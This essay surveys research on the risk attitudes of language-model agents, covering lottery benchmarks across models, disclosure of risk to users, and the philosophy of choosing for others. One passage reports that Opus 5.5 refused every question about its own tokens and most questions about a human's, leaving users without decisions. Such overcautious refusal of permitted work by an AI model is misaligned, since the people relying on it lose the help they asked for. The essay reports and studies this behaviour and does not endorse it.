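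Three of the models hardly reacted to the rewritten prompts. Excluding the 20% of versions with the most unusual results, GPT-5.6 and Grok had the same certainty equivalent in every version, and Gemini's differed by at most 0.004 tokens. Opus 5's differed by up to 0.91 tokens. Showing it all the sure payoffs together instead of separately changed its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, about 15% of the gamble's average payoff. It was also less consistent when the prompt stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for the others. Lower numbers mean greater stability here, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although one sentence of the paper describes it as more stable than the others.

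The researchers suspect that models have become more stable because they increasingly calculate each option's average payoff and choose the highest, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. In a separate test of fifteen OpenAI models, stability and risk neutrality generally increased with each generation. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Older models were also closer to risk-neutral when they saw the options side by side or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

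Models also gave stable, cautious answers in scenarios where a bad result had an explicit consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, so developers may be able to offer an agent that is both stable and cautious. In three such scenarios, rewording changed u by only 0.01 to 0.06, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three scenarios where a bad result just meant less of something.

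The researchers tentatively suggest that an explicit threshold gives a model one clear rule to follow. If they are right, telling an agent never to let an account fall below $5,000 might produce more stable caution than telling it to be careful with money. They haven't tested such instructions, though, and a strict limit would express only one part of a user's attitude to risk.

### Small trials and large sums

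To study the effect of stakes, the researchers used gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average, and raised the average from $10 to $10 million. Four of the six models they report on became more cautious as the stakes rose.

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million | Certainty equivalent of $5 million or $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% | $7.6 million |
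| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% | $9.2 million |

Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. Under constant relative risk aversion, the coefficient for Opus 5 would be about 0.4 at the lowest stakes and 1.1 at the highest, so no single coefficient describes the model at all stakes.

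A trial with small sums may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do with large ones. Suppose a risk-neutral fund manager tries Opus 5 on $10 gambles and finds its 5% premium acceptable. If she then lets it decide on a gamble worth $10 million on average, it might take a sure $8.5 million instead, when she would have preferred the gamble because it is worth $1.5 million more on average. Many users would want this extra caution, since Holt and Laury's participants also became more cautious when real prizes grew. But users can't know they will get it if the developer has measured the agent only at low stakes.

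Even when one test shows that stakes don't matter, another may not. The researchers also gave the models gambles worth $4 to $200 on average, with no context. In these, Llama 4 Maverick became more cautious as the sums grew. Its certainty equivalent was about $3.40 for a toss that paid $8 or nothing, a premium of 15%, but only about $123 for a toss that paid $400 or nothing, a premium of 38%. A developer who had seen only the first results would have told users that the model treats small and large sums alike.

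### Choosing for someone else

The next test used the gamble, for 20 tokens or nothing, but changed who would benefit. The models chose for themselves, for a human whose preferences they had to estimate, and for another AI.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
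| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Kimi, Opus, GLM, Gemini and Llama were more or less cautious depending on who would receive the payoff, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a human. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself but 7.98 when choosing for a human, about a fifth below the average payoff. The other four models showed no reliable difference, and GPT-5.6 had exactly the same certainty equivalent in all three cases.

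A developer who asked Opus 5 which option it preferred would therefore measure an attitude close to neutral, and then sell users a noticeably more cautious agent. When the researchers specified that each token was worth $10 to the human, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens, while those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 hardly changed. Developers should therefore test an agent in the role it will have, with payoffs like those its users will face. Because the models had no information about any particular person, even the cautious ones were only guessing what a typical human would want.

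### Realistic decisions and model profiles

Thirteen scenarios replaced tokens with more realistic outcomes. Six concerned human affairs, such as choosing a crop during a drought or a treatment for a fatal disease, and seven concerned an AI's own situation, such as its computing power or its freedom to act without review. Most models were nearly risk-neutral in most scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen, with premiums above 20%, particularly where the gamble could increase its own autonomy or influence. GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly risk-averse in only one.

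That scenario put the model in charge of a teachers' pension fund. It could choose a fund with a guaranteed annual return, or one with an equal chance of returning 12% or 2% a year for a decade. Even here, the models weren't consistent. When the guaranteed return was 5%, Opus 5 chose the safe fund in one answer because the teachers couldn't easily absorb ten bad years. In another answer, it chose the gamble, calculating that even an extremely cautious investor, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 10, would value it as much as a guaranteed return of about 5.9% a year.

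That calculation is right for a bet that lasts one year. But here a single draw determined the returns for the whole decade, so such an investor would value the gamble at only about 2.8% a year and should take the safe 5%. Both answers were long and sounded expert, so reading an agent's explanations can't replace counting its choices. The researchers also caution that a model's explanation may not reflect its actual reasons.

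The researchers then combined the thirteen scenarios with eight versions of the token test to build a risk profile for each model. Each profile records how cautious the model is on average, whether any domain moves it from risk-averse to risk-seeking or the reverse, and whether it switches to the sure payoff abruptly or gradually as that payoff rises. Every model except Qwen3-8B was risk-averse on average, and Opus 5 was far more so than GPT-5.6 or Gemini. No domain reversed any model's attitude to risk. Most models switched abruptly, which makes them easier to predict. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek often switched gradually, as people do.

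To measure the effect of the stories in the scenarios, the researchers compared each result with the model's choices in gambles of the same size and spread but with no story. The story made Opus 5 more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios. It affected GPT-5.6, Gemini and DeepSeek only in the pension scenario, and Sonnet 5 in none. A user might therefore prefer GPT-5.6 for predictable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, or Opus 5 if they want an agent to consider what a bad outcome would mean for the people affected, even though its behaviour is harder to predict.

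Profiles can become outdated when a developer replaces a model. The researchers also tested Opus 5.5, but left it out of their analysis because it refused so many questions. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 questions. Opus 5.5 refused every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a human. Its refusals depended heavily on how the question was presented. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. If a developer had used Opus 5 to build the cautious agent on a menu, upgrading to Opus 5.5 could have left users with an agent that often refused to decide.

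### A narrowing choice

Several model families have moved towards risk neutrality. In six of the seven families compared, the newer model chose the option with the higher average payoff more often than its predecessor did. Context shifted the choices of GPT-4o in 10 conditions and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13, but it shifted those of their successors in only one. The older models could already calculate averages, and arithmetic errors explain few of their cautious choices, but they gave more weight to the scenario. Among answers that followed the average, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

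If this trend continues, a menu of different companies' models will give users little choice. When choosing for a human, five of the nine models already had certainty equivalents between 9.46 and 9.58 tokens, and the most cautious, Kimi K3, had one of 7.76. Kate's would be 5. A user who made six safe choices on Holt and Laury's price list would have one between about 2.3 and 6.2, and the risk-seeking user who takes the square root of probabilities would have one of about 14. None of the nine default models comes close to any of these users.

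Some models are exceptions to the trend. Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 were more cautious than their predecessors in gambles without a story, and Opus 5 remained both cautious and sensitive to context. Developers can also widen the range of risk attitudes by steering a model away from its default. The trend makes steering more important, because offering a menu of competing models won't by itself give users a cautious, a moderate and a bold agent.

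Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, also found that models differ less than people do. They gave six slightly older models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and investing in a changing market. The people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models fell within a narrow part of that range.

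Their method separates attitude to risk from belief about danger. In each trial, the participant or model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decision into one of five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive. They fitted a curve relating the decisions to the danger ratings, so a model doesn't count as risk-averse if it takes few risks only because it overestimates the danger. The benchmark doesn't need this step because it states all the probabilities.

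Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. This is consistent with the benchmark's finding that Opus 5's caution depends on the scenario, because a model can become more cautious in some situations and still be bolder than the others. The stable order suggests that a developer could rank agents in one domain and expect the ranking to hold in others. But users can't tell from a ranking how much the agents differ, and the differences may be small.

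Such a ranking can fail badly, as it did for the sixth model, Grok 4, which was the most aggressive of the six with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. A developer who had tested it only on navigation would have given it the wrong label for managing savings. The perfect agreement holds only when Grok 4 is excluded, and agreement among five models is weak evidence about models in general.

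### From lotteries to agents' work

All the benchmark's gambles have even odds, so it doesn't measure how models treat unlikely disasters. An agent that tidies a company's files may face a 1-in-200 chance of deleting something irreplaceable. People often treat small probabilities differently from moderate ones, and models may too. Two agents that accept the same sure amount in place of a coin toss could therefore differ greatly in how readily they delete files.

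The benchmark's prompts also identify the gamble and state its odds. In real work, an agent has to notice that an action is risky and estimate how likely it is to go wrong. An agent with a cautious profile could still delete the folder if it never considered that someone might need it. Sun and colleagues' tasks are closer to real work, since the models had to infer the danger from incomplete information and the drone task involved up to 100 moves. But moving a drone on a grid is still very different from acting with access to a user's email and bank account.

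In real work, agents can often reduce a risk instead of accepting or refusing it, for example by making a backup, buying a refundable ticket or asking the user. The benchmark doesn't allow this because it offers only two options. Opus 5 pointed this out when it wrote that a real pension manager would usually divide the money between the two funds. An agent that looks bold in a lottery test might therefore take more precautions in practice than one that looks cautious.

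The researchers acknowledge that answers to lottery questions may not predict what agents do, and they leave it to future work to test whether their profiles predict an agent's willingness to cut corners or break rules. Fish and colleagues found that models' lottery choices didn't predict their advice on personal dilemmas, which is a reason to doubt that the profiles will. So before putting an agent on a menu, a developer should also have it carry out simulated tasks with the tools it will use, and record the risks it takes, including those the agent doesn't notice.

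## Whether users can choose well from such a menu

A menu gives a user control only if she can tell which option takes the risks she wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore require that the choice among off-the-shelf tools be informed. A choice is informed if the user knows what the options are, understands how their results are likely to differ, and can relate those differences to the task she is handing over. Someone choosing a travel assistant has to know that a riskier one exists, that it would get her to the airport later and make her miss more flights, and how much a missed flight would matter on this trip.

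Understanding the options doesn't help users if the options barely differ in practice. *AlphaAgents* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that pick shares and are prompted to tolerate different levels of risk. One agent recommended selling a company's shares because of their volatility when prompted to be risk-averse, but buying them when prompted to be risk-neutral. Risk-seeking prompts, however, produced answers almost indistinguishable from the risk-neutral ones, so a menu offering both settings would have given users a choice between nearly identical agents. The developers dropped the risk-seeking prompts from the final evaluation.

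### The pension model

Clatterbuck and colleagues base their model of disclosure on 401(k) plans, US workplace pensions in which employees choose investments from a list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fiduciary requirements for disclosure in participant-directed individual account plans* obliges a plan's administrator to tell employees enough "to make informed decisions", before they first choose and at least once a year afterwards. For each investment without a fixed return, employees get the average annual return over the past one, five and ten years, alongside the returns of a broad market index. They also get the running costs as a percentage and in dollars per $1,000 invested. The administrator must present all this in a chart that makes the investments easy to compare, in language the average participant can understand.

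A developer could copy most of this for a menu of agents. The benchmark would be especially useful for a new kind of product, because a user can't judge a 2% rate of missed flights without knowing how many flights people miss when they book for themselves. Employees normally get at least 30 days' notice when a plan changes the investments it offers. For agents, the notice would have to cover changes in how an agent behaves as well as changes to the menu.

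The pension rules are weaker on risk. The chart has to include returns and costs, but not how much an investment's value has fluctuated or the most it has lost. An employee may have to visit a website to find a description of the main risks.

Ten years can also be too short to show which portfolio has the higher long-run return. In Schwab's hypothetical figures, the aggressive portfolio returned 0.6 percentage points a year more than the moderate one. Even if the two always rose and fell together, the gap between them would vary by about 5 points from year to year, and confirming a difference of 0.6 points by the usual statistical standards would take around 500 years. But ten years of monthly returns would usually be enough to confirm that the aggressive portfolio fluctuates more. The pension chart therefore shows employees the returns, which are most affected by chance, and omits the size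 of the fluctuations, which they could rely on.

### A record for travel assistants

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply the model to a menu of three travel assistants: one very risk-averse, one less so and one risk-neutral. The developer would test them in simulations or with trial users, then publish the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the distribution of expenses, such as how many users paid more than the listed price for a ticket. These figures are more useful than the pension chart for a choice about risk, because they include how often things go wrong.

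The user still has to work out what the figures mean for her. Suppose the record for two of the assistants looked like this:

| | Cautious assistant | Bold assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Flights missed | 1% | 2% |
| Average time in the airport before a flight | 2 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |

For someone who takes 20 flights a year, the cautious assistant adds 15 hours of waiting each year and prevents an average of one missed flight every five years. She therefore waits an extra 75 hours for each missed flight she avoids. That might be worthwhile if she is flying to her daughter's wedding, but probably not if another plane leaves an hour later. Few people would work this out from the table, so the developer could let her enter how often she flies and do the arithmetic for her.

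A developer can't easily compile such a record for proxy agents. Each agent takes different risks for a different user, so their average results don't describe any single agent.

### How many trips a record needs

Missed flights are rare, so it takes many trips to tell a careful assistant from a lucky one. A standard formula gives the number of trips, n, that each assistant has to handle:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

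Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of missed flights. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two equally good assistants would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists, at 80%. With rates of 2% and 1%, n is about 2,300.

No user can collect this much evidence alone. A user who takes 20 flights a year would need 115 years with each assistant. If she tried each for 100 flights, which would take ten years in all, she would miss fewer flights with the better one only about 60% of the time. The two would tie about 21% of the time, and she would miss fewer with the worse one about 18% of the time.

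She would find out about the waiting much sooner. If her time in the airport had a standard deviation of 45 minutes, 16 flights with each assistant, all within two years, would be enough to detect the difference in the table. But she might never see the benefit of caution in her lifetime, so a user who relied on her own experience would probably decide that the cautious assistant was wasting her time.

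Her choice therefore depends on records pooled from many users. An assistant with 10,000 users who each fly once a month would handle 2,300 flights in about a week. Comparing agents on rarer failures takes far more data. To tell an agent that destroys an important file once in 1,000 tasks from one that does so once in 2,000, a developer would need about 47,000 tasks from each.

Pooled records can also mislead when different kinds of users choose different assistants. If people with tight connections prefer the cautious assistant, it may miss more flights than the bold one. A developer can avoid this by assigning assistants to trial users at random, or by giving every assistant the same simulated trips. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that records will be limited when agents first appear, which is when users know least about them.

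### How savers use disclosures

Research on savers provides a check on the premise that people will use a good record. *As easy as pie*, by Bateman, Dobrescu and colleagues, reports two experiments in which university staff and students chose among ten options from a real Australian pension fund, with payments that gave them a reason to choose carefully. Participants read a one-page summary of each option, in a format the regulator had designed to be easy to use. Each summary gave a target return, a pie chart of the assets, a minimum investment period, a risk level and the number of years in twenty in which the option could be expected to lose money.

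The pie chart had the largest effect on participants' choices. They preferred pies with more slices and slices of similar size, as if an evenly divided pie were a safe one. The risk information made no difference to about half of them. Higher expected returns often made an option less popular, and more than 20% of participants made choices that didn't fit any item in the summary. Participants had all the facts a menu of agents would need to provide, but many didn't use them as the regulator intended.

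The names of the options may not help either. The fund's "Balanced" option was expected to lose money in four years out of twenty. Its official risk level was "high", and the fund recommended it for investors with a high tolerance for risk. Someone who chose it by name could easily have expected less risk.

"Balanced" was also the fund's default for members who made no choice, and its assets were the least concentrated of the ten options. People can end up in a default like this because they do nothing or because they look for an even spread of assets. Earlier research reviewed by Bateman and colleagues found that savers facing large, complicated menus often accept the default or spread their money by a crude rule. *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* reports that many savers divide their contributions equally among the funds they pick, although it notes that an equal split can be rational.

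A user can't divide one flight booking equally among three assistants, but she might pick the middle assistant for a similar reason. By the earlier calculation with Schwab's portfolios, the moderate option is best only for people within a narrow range of attitudes to risk. A longer menu could match users more closely, but they would have more to compare, and more of them might accept the default.

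The format of the figures also matters. Thorp, Bateman and colleagues, in *Flicking the Switch*, found that pension members moved quickly from an expensive plan to a cheaper one when they saw the fees in dollars, and significantly more slowly when they saw percentages. Using the same experimental approach, Bateman, Dobrescu and colleagues, in *Flicking the Switch*, found that members used fee information accurately but were reluctant to switch in response to poor returns, even when switching was justified and the returns varied very little. So people can use a simple figure with an obvious meaning, but a track record is harder to use because they have to decide how much of it is luck.

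### One-year and thirty-year returns

People can also make different choices depending on the period an accurate record covers. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), the economists Benartzi and Thaler showed workers either one-year returns on shares and bonds or simulated thirty-year returns. Workers who saw the thirty-year returns put more of their retirement savings into shares. Benartzi and Thaler also found that many people who refused a series of favourable bets accepted it once they saw how the total was likely to turn out.

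Schwab's aggressive portfolio shows why the period matters so much. If its yearly returns follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, it has about a 32% chance of losing money in any one year but only about a 1-in-200 chance over thirty years. But the thirty-year figure isn't neutral, because it leaves out how much the final amount can vary. Under the same assumptions, a saver who invests $10,000 for thirty years is almost certain to make a gain, but has a 90% chance of ending up with anywhere between about $27,500 and $1.1 million.

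A larger and more realistic experiment found a weaker effect. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, gave 597 American adults $325 each to invest in four real funds and paid them whatever their investments were worth a year later. Some participants saw graphs of past one-year returns, some saw graphs of five-year returns, and some saw no graphs. Compared with the one-year graphs, the five-year graphs raised the share of money in US stocks by 4.2 percentage points but lowered the share in international stocks by 6.3 points. The total share in stocks didn't change significantly. International stocks had had very high returns in some single years, which stood out more in the one-year graph than in the five-year one.

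Participants who saw either graph put 9 to 11 points more in stocks than those who saw none. Beshears and colleagues think some participants hadn't known how well stocks had done in the past. Basic information changed people's choices more than its format did, which gives some support to publishing agents' records. But five years is much shorter than thirty, so this experiment doesn't rule out a large effect from very long periods.

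How often people see results could also affect how much risk they take. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least. Beshears and colleagues found no such effect when they paid some participants to check their returns weekly and others to check every six months. In a second experiment, they reproduced the 1997 result with a gamble that lost the whole stake two-thirds of the time and otherwise gained 250%. The effect disappeared when the possible outcomes were a 10% loss and a 25% gain.

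Clatterbuck and colleagues also propose that an agent contact its user after a particularly bad result, tell her how likely that result was and ask whether she still wants it to make such decisions. The probability would help her judge the decision and not just its outcome. But if the agent wrote only after failures, she would hear about every missed flight and none of the hours she had saved. A regular summary of both would give her a fairer basis for deciding whether to change assistants.

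### Choosing among AI agents

People may assume that an AI agent would choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment in which people made a series of economic decisions, including risky ones, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's choice. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice, and people with more experience of AI predicted no more accurately.

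He and colleagues describe these errors with a simple model:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average person's choice + r × (AI's choice − average person's choice)

Someone with accurate beliefs has a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. A higher ρ means she projects more of her own preferences onto the AI, and a lower r means she underestimates how far it differs from people in general.

Kate's certainty equivalent is $5 for the coin toss that pays $20 or nothing. Suppose the average person's is $8, the agent's is $9.50, and Kate has a ρ of 0.4 and an r of 0.3. She predicts that the agent's certainty equivalent is 0.4 × $5 + 0.6 × $8 + 0.3 × $1.50 = $7.25. If someone offers the agent a sure $8 instead of the toss, she expects it to accept, as she would, but it gambles. Nate has the same ρ and r but a certainty equivalent of $10, so he would predict $9.25 for the same agent. He is wrong by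 only $0.25, while Kate is wrong by $2.25.

He and colleagues show that such mistakes can lead people to delegate too much. In their model, even an improvement in the AI can leave some users worse off by leading them to hand over decisions they should have kept. The experiment used one older model, and participants didn't see a record of its choices, so a published record might correct some of the error. But a label like "moderate" probably wouldn't, because users could read their own idea of moderation into it. People also have trouble comparing agents built from their own data. Ellis and Huang's participants did no better than chance at picking the agent that matched them more closely.

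If a user finds the menu confusing, the developer could recommend an option based on her answers to a questionnaire, as investment firms do. But Schwab's questionnaire also counts investment knowledge and past investments, so a beginner who could stay calm through a large loss may get a recommendation that is too cautious for her.

She could also ask an AI system to choose for her, but the system's own default might then determine the choice. When Cho and colleagues told three models to answer Schwab's questionnaire as an individual investor, without further details, GPT-4o's answers scored as moderately aggressive, and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 as moderate. These models are now old, but any model that filled in missing facts about its user with its own assumptions would have the same problem.

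### Choosing badly and staying in control

A person can choose badly and still be in control, so none of this shows that a menu can't give users control. Suppose the woman with 20 flights a year reads the record, understands that she will wait 75 hours for each missed flight she avoids, and picks the cautious assistant anyway. Her friends may think she is wasting her time, but she knew what she was choosing and would have picked the bold assistant if she had minded missed flights less. If she picks the bold one and misses a flight in the first week, her bad luck doesn't show that she lacked control either.

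This defence works only if her wishes about risk affected what she picked. A saver who chooses the most evenly divided pie chart may choose the same one whether she wants more risk or less, in which case her choice sets the risks she takes without reflecting her attitude to risk. The same goes for someone who picks an agent by its name, or who wrongly assumes that it decides as she would. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that users who select a risk profile take some responsibility for the risks, but only if the choice is informed. A developer therefore can't pass on that responsibility just by getting a user to click on "moderate".

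It is less clear whether a user who keeps the default has control. She does if she knows about the alternatives and would switch if she wanted different risks. If she has never noticed the menu, the developer has in effect chosen for her.

A developer could check how far a choice depends on presentation by giving the same facts in another form. The difference between missing 1% and 2% of flights sounds small, but for someone who takes 20 flights a year, it raises the chance of missing at least one from 18% to 33%. If many users switch assistants when they see the yearly figures, the developer's choice of figures has been influencing theirs. Switching doesn't prove that the first choice was uninformed in every case, since some users may have learned something new. Showing both versions from the start would let users choose without depending on the developer's choice of format.

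To make an informed choice, users need to know only the facts about an agent that could change their minds. A traveller whose employer pays for her tickets can ignore the spread of fares, but if she doesn't know that the bold assistant misses twice as many flights, she hasn't chosen to take that risk.

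## Whose attitude to risk should govern the agent

Calibration and informed choice both let a user's own attitude to risk influence her agent, but whether it should is a separate question. The case of the cautious saver gives some reason to doubt that it should, because she would retire with less than half the money a bolder portfolio would have earned her. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for people who choose on behalf of others, such as relatives, doctors and financial advisers.

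### Three positions

Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) begins with a choice between two treatments for a life-threatening condition. One shortens the patient's life by two years for certain. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and a 90% chance of not shortening it at all, for an average loss of 1.8 years. Thoma thinks the patient could reasonably choose either treatment, even if every year of life is worth the same to her.

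Suppose the patient is Kate, who is unconscious, so her risk-neutral brother has to choose for her. Kate squares probabilities, which makes the gamble as bad for her as losing 3.42 years for certain. She would accept the certain loss of two years, while her brother would take the gamble if he were the patient. Thoma distinguishes three views of what he should do:

- On the *deferential* view, he should adopt Kate's attitude to risk if he knows it or can reasonably find it out, so he should choose the certain loss.
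- On the *required* view, there is one attitude he has to use when choosing for someone else, whatever he or Kate would choose for themselves. If that attitude is risk neutrality, he should choose the gamble.
- On the *permissive* view, he may use any reasonable attitude, including his own, so he may choose either treatment.

Clatterbuck and colleagues associate proxy agents with the deferential view. They associate off-the-shelf tools with the other two views, because the developer sets a tool's attitude to risk, either to meet some standard or by picking one of several reasonable options.

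Intuitions differ on whether we must defer to a person whose attitude to risk we know. According to Thoma, Buchak finds it intuitive that we must, whereas the philosopher Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves. Bovens points out that people feel responsible when a choice they made for someone else turns out badly, and may want to avoid being responsible for such an outcome. This argument is hard to apply to an AI agent, and if anyone is entitled to choose more cautiously for this reason, it is the developer.

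How people ordinarily choose for others is no better a guide. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's choices for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. People were sometimes more cautious on others' behalf and sometimes bolder.

### The case for deferring to the user

The case for deference combines three claims: a user's attitude to risk is hers to set, the agent acts in her name, and she bears the result. All three are true when Kate's agent books her a table for one, but for many other tasks at least one is doubtful.

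A user's attitude to risk can be hers to set only if more than one attitude is reasonable. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that many are. Anyone who chooses under uncertainty has to balance prudence, which means keeping the bad outcomes from being too bad or too likely, against venturesomeness, which means keeping the good outcomes very good. Buchak thinks no argument can show that one balance is right for everybody. In Buchak's example, someone who would much rather be a successful musician than a successful lawyer, but has only a 10% chance of succeeding in music, could reasonably choose either career. It would be unreasonable to give up music with a 98% chance of success or to pursue it with a 0.1% chance.

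Thoma asks whether an attitude to risk deserves the same respect as a person's goals. Suppose someone always picks the lettuce on the left when two are identical. A friend who buys her the one on the right hasn't disrespected her, because the habit doesn't matter. Caution may matter more, since it can be part of a person's character. But Thoma observes that a cautious person might want someone acting for her to be more daring than she is.

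Experiments with automated cars suggest that people sometimes want a car to drive more cautiously than they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare how people drove with how they wanted an automated car to drive. Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They preferred the style they believed was theirs, but they drove more aggressively than they thought.

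Age may affect these preferences too. In a 2018 simulator study by Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems, 20 younger drivers preferred automated driving that resembled their own, while 20 older drivers preferred unfamiliar styles that tended to be faster than theirs. These experiments measured comfort and enjoyment as well as preferences about risk, and participants in a simulator face no danger of a crash injury. Still, a car that copied its owner could be too aggressive for one person and too slow for another. If the user is entitled to choose the attitude to risk, the agent should follow the one she wants it to have, which may differ from the one she acts on herself.

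An agent acts in its user's name in some tasks but not others. Clatterbuck and colleagues count lawyers and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings speaks for its user, perhaps without telling anyone that it is an AI. If it cancels a meeting in the hope of getting a better one, the other person will regard that gamble as the user's, so the assistant has a duty to act as the user would. An agent that moves the user's savings between funds doesn't represent the user to anyone in this way.

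Human professionals who aren't representatives have more freedom. A doctor needn't order every test that a very cautious patient would like, and a financial adviser can refuse to help a client put all his savings into cryptocurrency. So an investment agent has a duty to defer to its user mainly because she has authority over her own money and bears the losses.

Users don't always bear the losses from their agents' risky decisions. If an employee's agent deletes a shared folder, her colleagues lose their work too, and a parent's agent may be investing a child's university fund. The more the losses fall on other people, the less the user's own attitude to risk can justify the decision.

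### A proxy for the end of life

The case for deference is especially strong for end-of-life care decisions, because the choice is the patient's, whoever speaks for her is supposed to express her wishes, and she bears the consequences. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build a prototype AI proxy for such decisions, described in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. In four workshops, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained it to decide whether they should receive cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their hearts stopped. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives disagreeing about what to do.

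The participants agreed with the agent's decisions 86.7% of the time. By comparison, Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The comparison favours the agent, though, because the participants had just told it what they wanted, whereas a human proxy often has to judge whether wishes from years ago still apply. As with Ellis and Huang's lotteries, some of the agreement may also reflect widely shared preferences, since most people would probably want CPR during a treatable infection.

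Despite the high agreement, participants didn't all want an independent proxy. Some saw the agent as a way to work out their preferences or learn about possible situations. Others wanted it to defend their wishes and reduce family conflict, and some wanted a human to approve its decisions. Deferring to a user therefore includes letting her decide how much authority the agent should have.

The experiment doesn't show how well the agent learned anyone's attitude to risk. One person may refuse CPR because she would hate to live bedbound, and another because she won't accept even a small chance of that outcome. A proxy can repeat their answers without distinguishing these reasons, but it would need to distinguish them if a doctor offered a new treatment with different odds.

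### The adviser who bet and won

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an attitude to risk can matter, using the example of an adviser who secretly gambled with a cautious client's savings and won. If the client's caution matters only *instrumentally*, as a strategy for getting money, he lost nothing, because the adviser won. Buchak understands attitudes to risk in this way. If his caution matters *intrinsically*, he values the safety of his savings for its own sake, and the bet took that safety away even though it made money.

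Clatterbuck and colleagues mention two reasons why someone might care about risk intrinsically, and the secrecy of the bet affects them differently. Some people find risk distressing, but the client felt no distress because he didn't know about the bet. Other people see caution as part of who they are and would feel alienated from decisions that ignored it. If the client is one of them, he has a complaint as soon as he finds out.

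This difference matters for delegation because an agent can spare its user some of the distress. A saver who avoids shares only because she hates watching prices fall might be happy to let an agent hold them for her if she rarely had to look. A saver who thinks gambling with a pension is irresponsible would still object. The two might give the same answers on a price list, so the agent would have to ask why they are cautious.

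The adviser's bet is a poor guide to how far a developer may depart from a user's attitude, because it was reckless. Even if caution is only a means to an end, the adviser exposed his client to an unreasonable chance of ruin, and he couldn't know that he would win. A closer comparison is an adviser who puts a client in Schwab's moderate portfolio when the client would have chosen the conservative one. Both portfolios are reasonable. If the moderate one earns more, then on the instrumental view the client has lost only his say in the decision. On the intrinsic view, he has also lost some of the safety he wanted.

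Thoma argues that the case for deference depends heavily on which view is right. If people value safety for its own sake, the usual reasons for respecting their goals also apply to their attitudes to risk. If caution is only a means, someone who pursues a person's goals with a different reasonable attitude to risk still serves her good. Respect for her autonomy might require deference anyway, but Thoma doubts it. Thoma adds that people may have both kinds of attitude, which would be hard to tell apart in practice.

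The instrumental view removes one objection to overriding a user, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to do so. If several strategies are reasonable and the user has asked for one of them, the developer needs a further reason to use another. A factual mistake might be such a reason, as when she avoids shares because she underestimates their past returns. But the developer can tell her the returns and let her choose again.

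### When the user's attitude is unknown

An agent can't defer to an attitude to risk that it doesn't know. For such cases, Buchak proposes a *Risk Principle*, which tells you to assume that the person has the most cautious attitude within reason unless you know that she has a different one. The aim is to make a choice that nobody could fault as too risky.

Buchak tentatively suggests that it isn't unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution. Raising probabilities to the power of 2.5 gives nearly this ratio. An agent using this rule would try the popular restaurant only if the chance of a table was at least 69%, compared with 63% for Kate and 40% for Nate. It would value a coin toss for $20 or nothing at about $3.54. Buchak says such an attitude is far more cautious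 than most people's.

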